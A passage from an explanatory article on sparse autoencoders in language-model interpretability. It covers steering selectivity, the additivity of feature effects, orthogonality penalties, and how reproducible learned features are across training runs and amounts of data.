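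The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, science and positive. The researchers could make two values, such as "science" and "positive", correlate as strongly as they liked by repeating some kinds of sentence more often. They did not change the language models, so the correlations affected only the autoencoders and probes trained using these sentences. The two models were Pythia-70M, with about 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion.

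The mean correlation coefficient requires no intervention and here averages each concept's correlation with its best feature. Probes, unsurprisingly, scored clearly higher than autoencoders until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9, because probes learn from labels. The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between the activations for two sentences, was one of the best autoencoders. Its score stayed steady even when two values were perfectly correlated in the training data.

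The autoencoders' coefficients were not higher because completeness, one of the DCI scores, was low. Disentanglement and informativeness were high, as was explicitness, which in this version measures whether a simple probe is enough. Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

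Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might change its own concept too little but would not change the other concepts.

**Steering.** For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They turned the features back into activations and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors could not affect the result. A probe on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value had changed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

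The selectivity of a feature is

change in the target value / sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts

ignoring the signs of the changes. It has no upper limit of 1, because the target is not part of the sum below the line. If the target is "science", the sum covers seven values: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. A selectivity of 0.29 would result if the log-odds of "science" changed by 2 and each of the other seven by 1. With a selectivity of 0.84, the target would change by almost six times as much as the average of the other seven.

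These are the average selectivities for three kinds of autoencoder, with the correlation between the two chosen concept values in brackets:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M (0.1) | Pythia-70M (0.9) | Gemma-2-2B (0.1) | Gemma-2-2B (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the target concept despite the low completeness, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. Some individual features did much better than these averages, with selectivities of up to 1.29. Stronger correlations in the training sentences did not consistently lower selectivity.

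Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together and found that the combined effect matched the sum of the separate effects almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). Suppose that steering the "science" feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5, and steering the "positive" feature raises them by 2. Steering both then raises them by about 2.5, so the features don't interact, even though the "science" feature still affects sentiment.

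Additivity is a much weaker property than separation. If effects on the output are linear, any two directions have additive effects, however badly they mix the concepts, so the codes rotated by 45 degrees would also pass this test. Additivity still makes steering more predictable, because someone who has measured each feature's side effects can add them up to predict the side effects of a combination.

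### Why a clean feature can have side effects

The experiment shows that steering a feature can change several concepts even when the feature tracks only one. This may be because detecting a concept is different from producing it. Mueller and colleagues chose features that responded to the concept in the input, and they cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues which found that such features almost never control the concept in the output.

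The model may also have learned a link between the concepts. If it has learned that scientific texts are seldom emotional, switching it to science should change the sentiment it predicts, even if the "science" feature contains only science. Similarly, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, even though temperature and colour have separate codes. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the feature mixes concepts, but it does show that steering the feature changes more than one concept.

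The set-up may account for part of the effect. Raising a feature to five times its highest normal value may produce activations unlike those the measuring probe was trained on. The ReLU autoencoders were also hardly sparse, with almost half of their features active at a time on Pythia, compared with about 2 per cent for Top-K, so their low selectivity may not generalise to sparser autoencoders. Sparse shift autoencoders worked on the last layer and the others on a middle layer, which could also explain differences between them.

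Both models are small, the sentences are much simpler than ordinary text, and four concepts with a few values each are a tiny sample of what a language model represents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often steering has side effects in large models. But it does show that high disentanglement scores don't guarantee selective control, even in a simple setting where the researchers knew every label.

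### Features at right angles

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects of interventions by making the features more nearly orthogonal. In their theoretical model, a concept's unwanted effect on the output depends on how much its direction overlaps with the others. They prove an upper bound on the average error after an intervention, part of which grows with the mean squared overlap between features. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. For three directions in a plane, the mean squared overlap is at least ¼, and it equals ¼ when the directions are 120 degrees apart.

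They applied this to Gemma 2 2B. They first took an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features and trained it further on mathematical problems, with a penalty on overlapping directions. They then inserted it halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through it, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it.

To test the result, the researchers found 12 features that stood for men's names and took 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for the name in a problem became active, they replaced it with another name's feature, which gave 3,960 cases (12 × 11 × 30). The new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well with and without the penalty. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one related to aquariums, and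 the model solved the problem correctly using the name "Aquaman".

This supports the idea that overlap between features limits precise control, but side effects fell only slightly. One measure, how much of the original answer survived the swap in the same order, rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and was below 0.763 with the two weaker penalties. Changing a name is also an easy case, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the solution doesn't depend on it. Since they retrained the model around the autoencoder, their results show that a model can be trained to have more separable features, not that the original model had them. Mueller and colleagues warn that methods aiming for orthogonal features may not recover independent mechanisms.

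### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

If sparse autoencoders uncovered the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each pair's features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B.

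Some of the features that only one of the two autoencoders found were interpretable, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

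Later results are more encouraging, though they use different models and measures. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features of Top-K autoencoders with suitable design choices. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in another about 75 per cent of the time, but many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

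Gerasimov and colleagues then found that switching off stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Individually, they seldom reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. The axes within that region apparently differed from run to run, which is another instance of the rotation problem.

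The amount of data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B that had seen 5 to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) with references that had seen 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU | Shared features, BatchTopK |
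|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of Top-K that shares a fixed number of active features across a batch of inputs. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far less data, so an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well with largely different features. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever someone treats a single feature as a scientific object.

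Unstable features also make steering ambiguous. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) defines concept extraction as identifying a hidden process that could have generated the activations. Several processes can fit equally well, and the effect of a steering instruction then depends on which one the autoencoder has found. Suppose one autoencoder describes the workshop's objects by shape s and colour c, and another by s and s × c. Someone switches the first code in the representation of a red cube from "cube" to "ball" and leaves the second unchanged. With the first autoencoder, the result represents a red ball. With the second, s × c is still 1 but s is now −1, so c must be −1 and the result represents a blue ball.

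Both interventions change the model, and researchers can measure how each change affects the model's output. Those measurements hold for the chosen feature even if no other autoencoder would find it. Calling the feature "shape" and saying that the model itself divides objects this way are both further claims. Identifiability theorems can support such claims only if the theorems' assumptions hold for the model's activations. Even then, the result would describe how the model represents objects, not how the workshop makes them.
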